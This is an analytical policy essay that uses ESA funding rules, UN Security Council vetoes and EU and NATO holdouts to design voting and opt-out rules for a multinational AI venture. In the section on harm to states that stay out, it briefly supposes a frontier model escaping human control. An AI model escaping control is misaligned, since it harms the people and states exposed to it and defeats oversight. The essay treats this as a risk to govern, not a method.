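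Each member has one vote in the Council, however much it pays, but under Article XI it cannot vote on matters that exclusively concern a programme it has not joined. The table shows the majorities that Article XI and Annex III require.

| Decision | Mandatory activities | Optional programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the activity | Majority of all members | Majority of all members |
| Setting the long-term funding | All members, for five years at a time | Each participant decides what to pledge |
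| Adopting the annual budget | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of participants |
| Starting a new phase | No separate rule | Two-thirds of participants, paying at least two-thirds of the contributions |
| Ending or changing the activity | Two-thirds of all members | To end it, two-thirds of participants, paying at least two-thirds of the contributions |

The version that Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2024), published has the same rules.

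ESA has therefore not abolished vetoes. Any member can block the five-year funding for mandatory activities, which make up about 20 percent of the budget, according to The Space Review's *A big win for European space*. ESA (2025) reported that the science budget stayed fairly stable for 20 years before the members agreed in November 2025 to raise it by 3.5 percent a year above inflation until 2028. The need for unanimity may have held it down, although governments may simply have had other priorities.

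A large contributor can also regain a veto inside an optional programme. In 2025 France pledged 53 percent of the funding for a programme supporting Ariane 6 rocket operations. Under the standard rule in Annex III, the other participants could not start a new phase without France, because they pay less than two-thirds of the contributions. They could still make their own arrangements to continue, but they would have to more than double their contributions to fund a phase of the same cost.

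### Exploration, from proposal to subscription

ESA's exploration programme pays for work on the International Space Station and for missions to the Moon and Mars. It already existed when ESA asked its members in 2025 to fund the next period. ESA's staff had spent almost two years preparing proposals for all its programmes, totalling €22.25 billion, including €3.77 billion for exploration.

Ministers met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November. After short public statements, they negotiated in private over several rounds. In each round, states could pledge money to the optional programmes, see what others had offered and adjust their own pledges.

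According to the final figures in ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), members and partners pledged €2.98 billion for exploration, 21 percent less than ESA had requested. Germany offered €885 million, Italy €835 million and France €342 million. Romania was the only full member that pledged nothing. Some states also indicated which parts they wanted to support. Spain, for example, assigned €119 million of its €134 million to work in low Earth orbit, and Hungary assigned €80 million of its €90 million to the Moon.

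The shortfall did not end the programme. ESA (2025) announced that it had the money to launch its Rosalind Franklin rover to Mars in 2028, prepare a lunar cargo lander called Argonaut, and develop a spacecraft to carry cargo to and from low Earth orbit. It also planned an extra ministerial meeting before the next regular one in 2028, because it expected its international partners to change their plans.

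Across all programmes, members pledged €22.3 billion, slightly more than ESA had requested. This was 31 percent more than in 2022, or 17 percent after inflation. The total includes mandatory activities, but most of the money was for programmes that states were free to refuse. This suggests that a joint project can raise large sums without forcing every member to pay for everything.

One advantage of opting out is that a slow government delays only its own money. The Netherlands had a caretaker government in November 2025 and could not yet commit an extra €110 million. Belgium also needed more time for part of its contribution. The other members went ahead, whereas the IMF has had to wait years for the US Congress to approve quota increases.

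Large states cannot easily stop projects they dislike, either. Germany, ESA's largest contributor, stayed out of Moonlight, a programme for communications and navigation around the Moon, and so did France. Nine states are paying for it, with Italy and Britain providing 91 percent of the money.

### Money as a veto

One or two rich states can stop a programme that depends on them by declining to pay. For adaptations to Ariane 6, ESA received less than half of the €304 million it wanted. The states in Moonlight decided not to start a proposed new part of the programme, and even without it they left 22 percent of the budget uncovered. Other programmes received more than they needed. The European Launcher Challenge, which supports companies developing new rockets, raised €902 million after ESA requested less than €500 million.

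ESA can't simply move the surplus to exploration, because each state chooses where its money goes. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* reports that ESA revises its spending plans after a shortfall or a surplus and then negotiates with the members. This can work for separate space missions, which ESA can shrink or postpone one by one. An AI venture could not necessarily get 79 percent of the value of a training run by paying 79 percent of its cost, so it would need to set a funding minimum and cancel the run if the pledges fell short.

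States may also change their minds. At the 2025 meeting, Britain moved €78 million out of TRUTHS, a British-led climate satellite, into other Earth observation programmes. The Czech Republic and Greece also moved smaller sums out of TRUTHS.

Under Annex III, a participant may normally leave during a phase only if costs have risen more than 20 percent above the agreed budget, and it must still pay its share of contracts that the participants have already approved for that phase. A similar rule would suit an AI venture, since a data centre is of little use if its main funder leaves before construction is finished. But the rule would also keep a state paying for a project it had come to consider dangerous. The founders could let a member withdraw for safety reasons at any time but require it to keep paying for contracts already signed.

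The countries that pay most may also get most of the benefits. Just after the Bremen meeting, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, announced that the agency's three seats on American missions to Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon, would go to astronauts from Germany, France and Italy, the three largest contributors to exploration. Agence Europe's *Josef Aschbacher calls on Europe to speed up its space autonomy* reports that changes to the American lunar programme have since affected Gateway.

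### Contracts for those who pay

Governments also join optional programmes because the money comes back to their own companies. ESA measures this with a return coefficient, defined in Annex V as a state's share of the value of ESA's contracts divided by its share of the contributions. A state that pays 10 percent of the contributions and receives 8 percent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. Technologically interesting work counts for more in the calculation. The ideal value is 1, and the Council may not set the minimum below 0.8. If a state seems likely to fall below the minimum, correcting this takes precedence over ESA's ordinary rules for awarding contracts.

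In practice, members get back between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. The geo-return rule encourages states to contribute, but it can make programmes more complicated, slower and more expensive. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Space industry* adds that the rule favours countries with weaker industries and can prevent ESA from choosing the cheapest supplier.

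In a 2024 report for the EU on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended abolishing the geo-return rule in the short term (European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy* summarises the report's advice on space). The French minister Philippe Baptiste made the same demand in Bremen. Aschbacher answered earlier calls for abolition by saying that the members strongly supported the rule. The industry association Eurospace, in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, describes a delicate balance between simpler procurement and the interests of newer space nations. The rule's overall cost is hard to estimate because governments might contribute less without it.

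ESA has tried to relax its geographic return rule instead. A team of officials and industry representatives recommended fewer separate calculations and more flexible programmes. In the Launcher Challenge, companies can choose their partners freely, and governments can adjust their contributions afterwards to match the contracts their industries receive. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some people in the industry doubted whether governments would accept this.

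The reform gives companies more freedom to choose suppliers, but the first pledges to the Launcher Challenge suggest that governments still want to support domestic companies. France pledged all of its €179 million to MaiaSpace, a French company, and Spain pledged all of its €169 million to PLD Space, a Spanish one. Germany pledged 98 percent of its €363 million to two German companies.

An AI venture that copied the return rule might have to split a computing cluster among several countries or hire weaker suppliers. The venture could return computing time instead. A state that paid 10 percent of the cost of a data centre would get 10 percent of the hours for its own researchers, and the venture could build the centre on the most suitable site. Governments that joined to create jobs at home might find this less attractive.

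### Harm to states that stay out

Opting out would suit many of an AI venture's projects. If some members wanted to build a data centre, train a model to read medical scans or improve translation between their languages, they would pay for the project and get most of the benefits. A member that opted out would lose little except access.

Opting out works much less well for a frontier training run. A state can refuse to contribute, but if the model escapes human control or someone steals its weights, the harm may reach that state anyway. Similarly, a government can keep a deployed model out of its own ministries and perhaps ban it at home, but it can't stop a user abroad from using the model in a cyberattack on its hospitals, and it can't opt out of the effects of a public release of the model's weights.

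Participants have no financial reason to count the harm to others. Suppose that five of the venture's nine members want to pay for a training run. Each of the five expects to gain $6 billion after costs, but the risk of an accident imposes an expected loss of $4 billion on each of the nine. The five proceed because each still expects a net gain of $2 billion. The four members that opted out have a combined expected loss of $16 billion, so the nine together can expect to be $6 billion worse off.

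Opting out can also bring back the unilateralist's curse. Suppose three willing states are enough to fund a project. With nine members and the same 20 percent error rate as before, at least three members would support a dangerous model 26 percent of the time, while a majority of the nine would support it 2 percent of the time.

Another difficulty is that a state that opts out might still be entitled to a copy of the weights. Under Article III of ESA's Convention, all members may use, free of charge, technical data that the agency owns, including data from programmes they did not join. If an AI venture copied this rule and treated weights as technical data, every member could demand a copy, which would increase the chance of a leak. The founders would have to exclude weights from the rule.

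### Optional projects below a risk threshold

A venture could make projects below a risk threshold optional for its members, as at ESA. For projects above the threshold, every member would vote on whether the project could go ahead, but only the states that joined would pay for it.

ESA already has some elements of this system. A majority of all members must accept an optional programme before it can begin, although those that don't plan to join have little reason to refuse. Two-thirds of all members must approve the rules for transferring ESA's technology outside their territories. Members also set common limits on what optional programmes may do, because the Convention restricts the agency to peaceful purposes. Before the Bremen meeting, they debated whether this allowed surveillance satellites, and concluded that ESA could work on defence if the work was not aggressive.

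An AI venture would need a stricter vote than ESA's simple majority. In the training-run example, the five participants would win a majority vote and impose the loss on the other four members. A two-thirds requirement would prevent that. The founders could go further for the release of weights and let any single member block it.

But members that do not pay may object too readily. They share the risk but not the benefit, so even a small risk gives them a reason to vote no. If each participant in the example gained $10 billion instead of $6 billion, the nine members together would gain $14 billion from the run, but the four outsiders would still lose $4 billion each. The participants could solve this by paying each outsider $4 billion or giving it access of equal value. Under a two-thirds rule, however, they would need only one outsider's vote and could leave the other three worse off. A rule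 that shared benefits with every member would be fairer than buying single votes.

The states that want a project will also be tempted to classify it as low-risk. Computing power is simple to measure and members could check it before training starts, but better methods may make a smaller model just as dangerous as a larger one. Tests of the model's abilities would be more accurate, but are possible only once training is under way. The founders could use a limit on computing power for training decisions and tests for deployment decisions. To guard against misclassification, they could let an independent board, or any three of the nine members, send a project to a joint vote.

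A project might also cross the threshold after it has begun. ESA divides programmes into phases, and only the participants vote on whether to start the next one. An AI venture could also divide its projects into phases, but require a vote of all its members before the next phase if a model has become more capable than its sponsors expected.

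## Do vetoes paralyse a body? The Security Council's record

If a venture's members must vote on its most dangerous projects, those with a veto might block every one. Critics of vetoes expect this kind of gridlock and cite the United Nations Security Council as their main example. Defenders of the Council's veto say it keeps the great powers in the organisation and prevents war between them.

### Article 27 and the bargain of 1945

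The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, every decision needs nine votes. On matters of substance these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five can block a proposal alone. They cannot veto procedural decisions, but they have sometimes vetoed treating a question as procedural and then vetoed the proposal itself. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) calls this the double veto.

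By abstaining, a permanent member can let a Security Council resolution pass without endorsing it, although Article 27 of the UN Charter, read literally, would make an abstention a veto. The Council has followed this practice since its first year, and the International Court of Justice accepted it in 1971. Under the IMF's special majorities, by contrast, an American abstention is enough to block a proposal. If an AI venture copied the Council's practice, a state could record its doubts about a training run without stopping the run.

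The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) gives several reasons for it. Any member of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could block action, which had led to gridlock, so the new rule gave fewer states a veto. The League had also suffered from the absence of the United States. The great powers also wanted to be able to stop military action that might involve their own forces.

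Smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference later that year. They argued that the veto violated the equality of states, and that naming permanent members would make it hard to adapt when power shifted. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. The smaller states did win a supermajority requirement, which they had insisted on, according to Forethought. Today any seven members can defeat a proposal by withholding their votes.

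The five permanent members must all ratify any amendment to the Charter, so each can also veto the loss of its veto.

The Council should do very little by James Coleman's measure of a body's power to act, which is the share of possible vote combinations that pass a proposal. If each of the 15 members votes yes or no, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Only 848 of them, or 2.6 percent, pass, because passing takes yes votes from all five permanent members and at least four others. Without the veto, 9,949 combinations would pass, or 30 percent.

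### The great-power argument

The case for the veto rests partly on participation, like the case for the American veto at the IMF, and partly on preventing war. If a majority could order sanctions or military action against a great power, enforcing the order might start the kind of war that the UN exists to prevent. The veto lets the threatened state block the order before anyone has to enforce it. Russia still defends the veto in these terms. РАПСИ's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Anna Evstigneeva, called the veto a guarantee against new global threats.

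The record is consistent with this argument. No permanent member has left the UN, whereas Germany, Japan and Italy left the League. The permanent members have also avoided all-out war with each other since 1945, although American and Chinese troops fought in Korea before the Beijing government held China's seat. But nuclear weapons could explain this peace just as well, and we can't observe how the same decades would have gone without a veto.

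### Vetoes by country and period

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes on 265 proposals up to 7 April 2026. Russia and China vetoed another draft in September, and Russia alone vetoed one in October.

| State | 1946–1989 | 1990 to 7 April 2026 | September and October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 114 | 42 | 2 | 158 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 0 | 94 |
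| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 1 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 232 | 88 | 3 | 323 |

Vetoes have become more frequent again. According to Security Council Report, they defeated 30 drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014, and 37 in the ten years after that. They defeated seven drafts in 2024, the most in any year since 1986.

A state that casts few vetoes is not necessarily restrained. The United States cast no veto until March 1970. Before then it usually had a majority on its side and could defeat a proposal without using its veto, while the Soviet Union was often alone. Decolonisation brought in many new members with different views, and since 1970 the United States has used the veto more than any other permanent member. The leading state in an AI venture might likewise rarely need its veto at first, then use it often once new members had joined.

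The Security Council adopts far more resolutions than its permanent members veto. It passed resolution 2774 in February 2025 and had reached resolution 2815 by 30 January 2026, according to Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026). That is 41 resolutions in about eleven months, compared with an average of about 11 a year in the Council's first 21 years. Vetoes defeated two drafts in the same eleven months. The total rules out general paralysis, but it overstates how much the members newly agree on, because many of today's resolutions only renew existing missions or sanctions.

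The deadlock is concentrated in a few conflicts. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 58 draft resolutions defeated by veto between 2000 and September 2025. Almost two-thirds concerned either Israel and the Palestinians (19) or Syria (18).

### Five blocked proposals

Each of these drafts had more than the nine votes it needed.

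| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2014 | Refer the situation in Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 25 February 2022 | Deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 11–1–3 | Russia |
| 18 September 2025 | Demand a ceasefire in Gaza and the release of hostages | 14–1–0 | United States |
| 17 September 2026 | Keep experts monitoring sanctions on Iran for another year | 11–2–2 | Russia, China |
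| 30 October 2026 | Continue the UN's work in Western Sahara on the basis of a Moroccan plan | 11–1–3 | Russia |

The war in Syria had killed more than 250,000 people by August 2015. Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on it, ten of them together with China. It is hard to say how many lives the drafts would have saved. A referral to the International Criminal Court would have let the court investigate, but it has no police force and would have depended on governments to arrest suspects. The clearest harm was to humanitarian aid, because the UN needed the Council's permission to send supplies across the border without the Syrian government's consent. Russia vetoed renewals of this permission in July 2022 and July 2023, though the members agreed on another renewal after the 2022 veto.

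The Council could not act against Russia over Ukraine because Russia, a permanent member, vetoed the resolution. The resolution would hardly have stopped the Russian army. It mattered more that the Council could not impose sanctions binding on every country, so governments that wanted sanctions had to impose their own.

The United States vetoed several drafts demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. A ceasefire it had helped negotiate took effect in October 2025, a few weeks after the last of these vetoes. An American official could argue that the veto left room for a workable agreement, though a critic could answer that the fighting had gone on for months after the first calls to end it.

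The Western Sahara veto also let an existing peacekeeping mandate lapse. The UN had kept a mission there since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire between Morocco and the Polisario Front, which seeks independence. The mandate needed regular renewal. Accounts of the American draft differ. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, writes that it would have ended the peacekeeping mission in April 2027 and created a political one, while Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, describes a one-year extension under another name. Russia objected that the draft prejudged the outcome of negotiations. Its own draft, a simple one-year renewal, got three votes in favour, with the United States against and 11 members abstaining. Both sides had proposed to keep a UN presence, but the mandate expired the next day and the UN began to close the mission.

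### What the counts leave out

Many proposals never reach a vote because a permanent member has threatened to veto them, or because everyone assumes it would. Diplomats call this the hidden or pocket veto. Security Council Report says such threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. Global Policy Forum lists crises that the Council never discussed because a permanent member considered them its own business, including Chechnya, Tibet and Northern Ireland.

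Columbia SIPA's *Bargaining in the UN Security Council*, which presents a book of the same name, explains why this happens. The Council has little time for full meetings, so the members that set its agenda avoid issues that would end in a veto. They also write drafts with limits that a reluctant power can accept. Russia and China had serious misgivings about the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Because they could veto resolution 1674, which endorsed parts of the principle, its text was weakened. They accepted it because it restricted what the Council could do and required the Council's approval for any action.

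This effect is difficult to measure. The UN normally publishes a draft only when its sponsors expect it to pass, and threats made in private leave no record. Security Council Report suggests that a research institute systematically interview Council members to record who made each threat, how they made it, and what the draft would have done. Without such a record, a study of vetoes misses the drafts that sponsors abandoned because of a threat.

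The official counts also omit other ways of blocking. A permanent member's vote against a proposal is not a veto if the proposal would have fallen short of nine votes anyway, so the American vote against Russia's Western Sahara draft is not counted. The counts also leave out the informal polls the Council uses to choose a Secretary-General, in which one permanent member's objection is enough to stop a candidate. The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two permanent members opposed the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan, and one opposed her rival Lana Nusseibeh.

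But the counts can exaggerate deadlock too. Governments sometimes force a vote they know they will lose to embarrass an opponent. *As seen with Venezuela, Council members are increasingly using votes to highlight their differences* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) describes two rival drafts on Venezuela that failed on the same day. Russia has told the General Assembly that vetoes often result from such tactics. A rise in vetoes may therefore partly reflect a greater willingness to quarrel in public.

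### Ways around the veto

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, and the other members recommended military help for South Korea. The Soviet delegation then returned, and its veto kept the Council from doing more. In November the General Assembly responded with the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including the use of force. Nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no one can veto the referral because it is a procedural decision. The Assembly can also convene itself by majority vote, but its recommendations need a two-thirds majority.

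The Council has referred eight matters to the Assembly in this way, most recently Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly has invoked the procedure five times itself. The Assembly deplored the invasion of Ukraine within days and later recommended a register of the damage, which the Council of Europe set up in May 2023. It also demanded a ceasefire in Gaza. Outside the procedure, it created a body in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. It has recommended the use of force only once, in Korea in 1951. It cannot bind anyone, and the procedure has not given it the power to stop a war.

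Another rule, from April 2022, requires the Assembly to debate any veto by a permanent member within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same subject. The vetoing state may speak first. It doesn't have to explain itself, but by the end of 2025 every state that had cast a veto had given an explanation. allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* reports 15 of these debates before the one on Western Sahara in November 2026. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, and the debate need not lead to a resolution.

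Security Council Report concludes that the rule has made the Council more accountable but has not curtailed vetoes. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's official list, *Security Council*, contains 20 vetoed drafts from 2015 to 2021, or about three a year. There were 17 between the rule's adoption and September 2025, or about five a year. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably explain most of the increase, and there might have been more vetoes without the rule. Still, having to give reasons has not stopped states from vetoing drafts when they care about the outcome.

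Voluntary restraint has worked no better. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the proposal. A similar code of conduct has 130 supporters. Among the permanent members, only France backs the proposal and only France and the United Kingdom back the code, and neither country has cast a veto since 1989.

### Restraint and paralysis in an AI venture

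The Security Council's record is most relevant to an AI venture where a blocked vote has similar consequences. A vetoed ceasefire resolution usually leaves a war running, while a vetoed proposal to release an AI model's weights leaves the venture with the weights and the public without them, as before. The 60 vetoes of applications for UN membership are a closer comparison, and they mostly caused delay. Japan, Italy and Ireland all joined after Soviet vetoes, but South Korea, whose membership the Soviet Union vetoed in 1957 and 1958, did not join until 1991. For a useful and safe model, a delay as long as South Korea's would amount to a permanent ban.

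A veto over the venture's own enforcement is much closer to the Council's worst failures. If inspectors suspect that one member is secretly training a frontier model at home, and that member can veto an inspection or its own suspension, it can keep training the model.

Vetoes have also stopped panels of experts from reporting on breaches of UN sanctions. In March 2024 Russia ended 14 years of expert monitoring of North Korea with a veto, and in September 2026 it and China blocked the panel on Iran. They argued that the sanctions on Iran had lapsed, which the Western members dispute. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) quotes the British ambassador's accusation that Russia received missiles from North Korea and drones of Iranian design for its war in Ukraine. If she is right, Russia voted against panels that would report on its own arms purchases.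 Monitoring of Iran had stalled well before the veto, because China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for the panel in April and the members had not agreed on a chair for the sanctions committee. The International Atomic Energy Agency continued to report on Iran's nuclear programme because it is a separate body. An AI venture could protect its inspectors in the same way, by giving them a permanent mandate and their own budget.

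The founders could also take away the accused member's vote. Article 27 already requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Members followed this rule in eight cases between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. Nobody outside the Council decides who is a party to a dispute, and the rule does not cover votes on sanctions or force. A venture could let its independent safety board decide which member must abstain, and apply the rule to votes on inspections and penalties.

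A recusal rule that covered only the accused would still let its allies veto action against it. The United States has cast most of its recent vetoes on behalf of Israel, and Russia began vetoing draft resolutions on Syria years before its own forces joined the war. Such a rule would have allowed many of these vetoes. For enforcement decisions, a venture would do better with a voting threshold that no two allies could block by themselves.

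A venture could gather evidence that the Council lacks on whether a veto was useful restraint or harmful paralysis, because it would still have the model that a member had refused to release. Historians cannot rerun the Syrian war with a different vote, but the venture's evaluators could keep testing the model on closed computers. The veto would have been useful if they later found a serious danger that the other members had missed, and probably a mistake if years of tests found nothing and similar models elsewhere caused no harm.

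The venture could also compare each member's objections with the test results that member had at the time. A cautious member would object more often to models with worse results, and would withdraw its objection once the developers had fixed the problem. A member protecting its own companies or allies would object to the same sponsors regardless of the results. Both comparisons would need a confidential register of every proposal, including those that sponsors withdrew or weakened after a veto threat, because the most effective threats would not appear in the formal votes.

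## Do members sell their consent? EU unanimity and NATO consensus

A government that refuses to approve a training run may be a sincere objector, which thinks the run is dangerous and would rather have no project than the one proposed. Or it may be a holdout, which would accept the project, and might even gain from it, but withholds its consent to obtain a concession, often on an unrelated matter. Both cast the same vote, so the other members have to tell them apart by what would change it. Better safeguards might satisfy a sincere objector, while a holdout will accept a concession that leaves the project unchanged.

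### The price of the last vote

Suppose eight members of a nine-member venture would together gain 100 from a project, and the ninth would neither gain nor lose. If the rules require unanimity, the ninth can demand 99, because the others would still gain 1.

Now suppose the ninth member expects the project to cost it 20. Any payment between 20 and 100 would leave every member better off, so a request for compensation doesn't prove that a member is insincere. If the ninth instead expects to lose 130, the others cannot afford to compensate it, and its veto stops a project that would do more harm than good.

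A holdout could get 99 only if it made one final offer and the others believed it was final. Usually they would make a counter-offer, and the result would depend on how much each side lost by waiting. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns to propose a split, and each round of delay makes an agreement worth less to them. If each round reduces the agreement's value by 20 percent for the eight members and 5 percent for the holdout, a holdout that makes the first offer gets 83 of the 100. If the percentages are swapped, it gets 21.

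The price also depends on what the eight can do alone. If they could carry out a smaller project worth 70 without the ninth member, they would pay at most 30 for its consent.

Repeated dealings usually reduce what a holdout demands, because it will need the others' votes later. A member that extracts 30 today ends up worse off if the others then block ten projects worth 4 each to it. But if the group always meets such demands, every member has a reason to refuse next time. If two members each demand 60 for the same project, their demands exceed the whole gain and the project fails.

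The form of payment matters too. Governments rarely pay cash for a vote, since their own voters would object, so they look for another side payment that costs them little and is worth a lot to the holdout. If the only thing they can offer costs them 40 and is worth 10 to the holdout, there may be no deal.

### Finland and Sweden join NATO

The North Atlantic Treaty requires unanimous agreement to invite a new member, and every existing member must then ratify the decision. Finland and Sweden applied on 18 May 2022, twelve weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the end of September, all 30 members except Turkey and Hungary had ratified both applications. Finland joined on 4 April 2023, and Sweden on 7 March 2024, almost 22 months after applying.

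| Holdout | What it asked for | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Action against Kurdish militants and their supporters, extraditions, an end to limits on arms exports, and American F-16 fighters | Tougher Swedish terrorism laws, renewed arms exports, few extraditions, and approval to buy the F-16s |
| Hungary | An end to Swedish criticism of its democracy | A visit from Sweden's prime minister and a deal to buy four Swedish Gripen fighters |

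Turkey's objection was partly sincere. The Kurdistan Workers' Party had fought the Turkish state since 1984, and the EU and the United States also classed it as a terrorist organisation. In a memorandum of 28 June 2022, Finland and Sweden promised to deal quickly with Turkish extradition requests and confirmed that they had no arms embargo against Turkey. Sweden amended its constitution and, from June 2023, made it a crime to take part in a terrorist organisation.

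President Erdoğan publicly linked ratification to the US sale of F-16s to Turkey, which had nothing to do with Swedish conduct. Members of the US Congress refused to approve the sale until Turkey ratified. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership on 23 January 2024, and three days later the American government approved the sale, worth $23 billion. Although Sweden was the applicant, the United States made the most valuable concession.

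Hungary got less. By February 2024 it was the only member that had not ratified Sweden's membership, so all the pressure fell on it. It also had to pay for the Gripens. Its parliament approved the membership on 26 February, three days after the two prime ministers announced the sale.

The delay could have harmed NATO much more. Britain and the United States offered Sweden security assurances while it waited, and Russia, occupied with its war in Ukraine, did not test them. Had Sweden faced an imminent attack, Turkey could have demanded more for its consent, though its allies might also have been less willing to forgive it.

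### Hungary's vetoes before April 2026

The European Union passes most laws by qualified majority but needs all 27 members to agree on foreign policy, enlargement and its long-term budget. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary repeatedly used its veto in these areas while the EU was withholding money from it over corruption and the independence of its courts.

In December 2022 Hungary blocked an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. It dropped both objections in a deal in which the other governments approved its pandemic recovery plan and froze €6.3 billion of its EU funding instead of €7.5 billion.

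A year later the leaders had to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. On 13 December 2023 the European Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary. The next day Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks. The timing suggests a trade but does not prove one. The Commission said Hungary had earned the money by reforming its courts, but the European Parliament sued, arguing that the reforms were inadequate. Orbán was more explicit about trading his consent when he then blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine and told Hungarian radio that he would use the negotiations to claim all the money Hungary was owed.

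Orbán gave way on 1 February 2024. The other governments had prepared to fund Ukraine without Hungary and had discussed withholding more of its money. Orbán had wanted a veto over the package every year, but once the others had a fallback, he settled for an annual debate and a possible review after two years.

In December 2025 the EU agreed to lend Ukraine another €90 billion. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic secured exemptions from paying for the loan. But Britské listy's *EU se dohodla na uvolnění úvěru ve výši 90 mld. eur* (2026) points out that Hungary could still veto it despite its exemption. The EU budget guaranteed the loan, and changing the long-term budget required unanimity.

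Hungary used the veto in early 2026, accusing Ukraine of deliberately delaying repairs to the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia. Ukraine blamed Russian attacks for the damage. The dispute also held up a sanctions package the EU had hoped to adopt by 24 February. Economists expected Ukraine to begin running out of money by June, so delay was far more harmful to Ukraine than to Hungary.

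Orbán lost the parliamentary election on 12 April. HotNews.ro's *Ungaria renunță la veto, iar UE face un pas major* reports that Hungary lifted its veto ten days later, after the Hungarian oil company MOL learned that oil would flow again. The EU formally approved the loan on 23 April, according to Associated Press' *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026). It is hard to tell whether Orbán's defeat or the return of the oil he had demanded mattered more.

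### Hungary's vetoes after Orbán

After winning the election, Péter Magyar soon removed two of the largest obstacles. On 3 June 2026 his government lifted Hungary's 17-month veto on Ukraine's accession talks (Interfax-Ukraine, *Hungary lifts 17-month veto on Ukraine's EU membership bid*, 2026). In return, Ukraine agreed to expand the linguistic, educational, cultural and political rights of its Hungarian minority. Two days later, it was reported that Hungary had also lifted its block on €6.6 billion of military aid, though legal steps remained (Zavadska, *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid*, 2026).

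But the new government kept bargaining. The EU divides accession talks into six subject clusters, and every member must agree to open each one. According to Actualno's *Унгария даде зелена светлина* (2026), Hungary delayed further clusters until the Ukrainian parliament amended the law on minority education. Hungary let two proceed on 7 October, then declined on 27 October to approve the preparatory work for the last two. Ukraine's ambassador in Budapest denied that this was a block and attributed it to a request for more time.

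Hungary withdrew its objection on 18 November without ever explaining it. Diplomats told the Kyiv Independent that Magyar's government had wanted to avoid looking too soft on Ukraine, and that they expected the formal opening in December (*Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine, Moldova EU membership bids*).

EU applicants must protect their minorities, so minority rights are more closely connected to membership than an oil pipeline is to a loan. *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?* (Jarábik, 2026) describes the June agreement as a compromise that recognised a long-standing Hungarian concern. The change of government therefore made Hungary's demands more relevant and easier to satisfy, but Hungary could still ask for something at each of six separate decisions.

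Magyar's government has also declined to pay for some aid. In November 2026 Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria said they did not intend to take part in a €45 billion loan to Ukraine. The Commission's president still expected every member to support it, according to The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026). A week later several prime ministers still wanted to opt out, The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe’s Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026) reports.

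### Renewing sanctions every six months

Any EU member can block a new sanction. For years, a member could also end the EU's existing sanctions on Russia, because they expired unless all 27 governments renewed them every six months. One government could therefore threaten to let the sanctions lapse for everyone on the list unless a few names were removed.

In June 2026 EU members renewed the economic sanctions, such as those on energy, for a full year, which they had never done before. European Pravda's *Словаччина все ще блокує продовження санкцій* (2026) attributes the change to Orbán's defeat. The members then tried to extend the separate list of about 3,000 sanctioned people and organisations for a year too, but Slovakia insisted on six months and wanted several names removed.

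France joined Slovakia in asking the EU to remove Alisher Usmanov, a Russian-Uzbek billionaire, from its Russia sanctions list. A French diplomatic source cited a national security issue and requests from international partners, according to Reuters' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal*. On 14 September, a day before the list would have expired, ambassadors extended it by one week.

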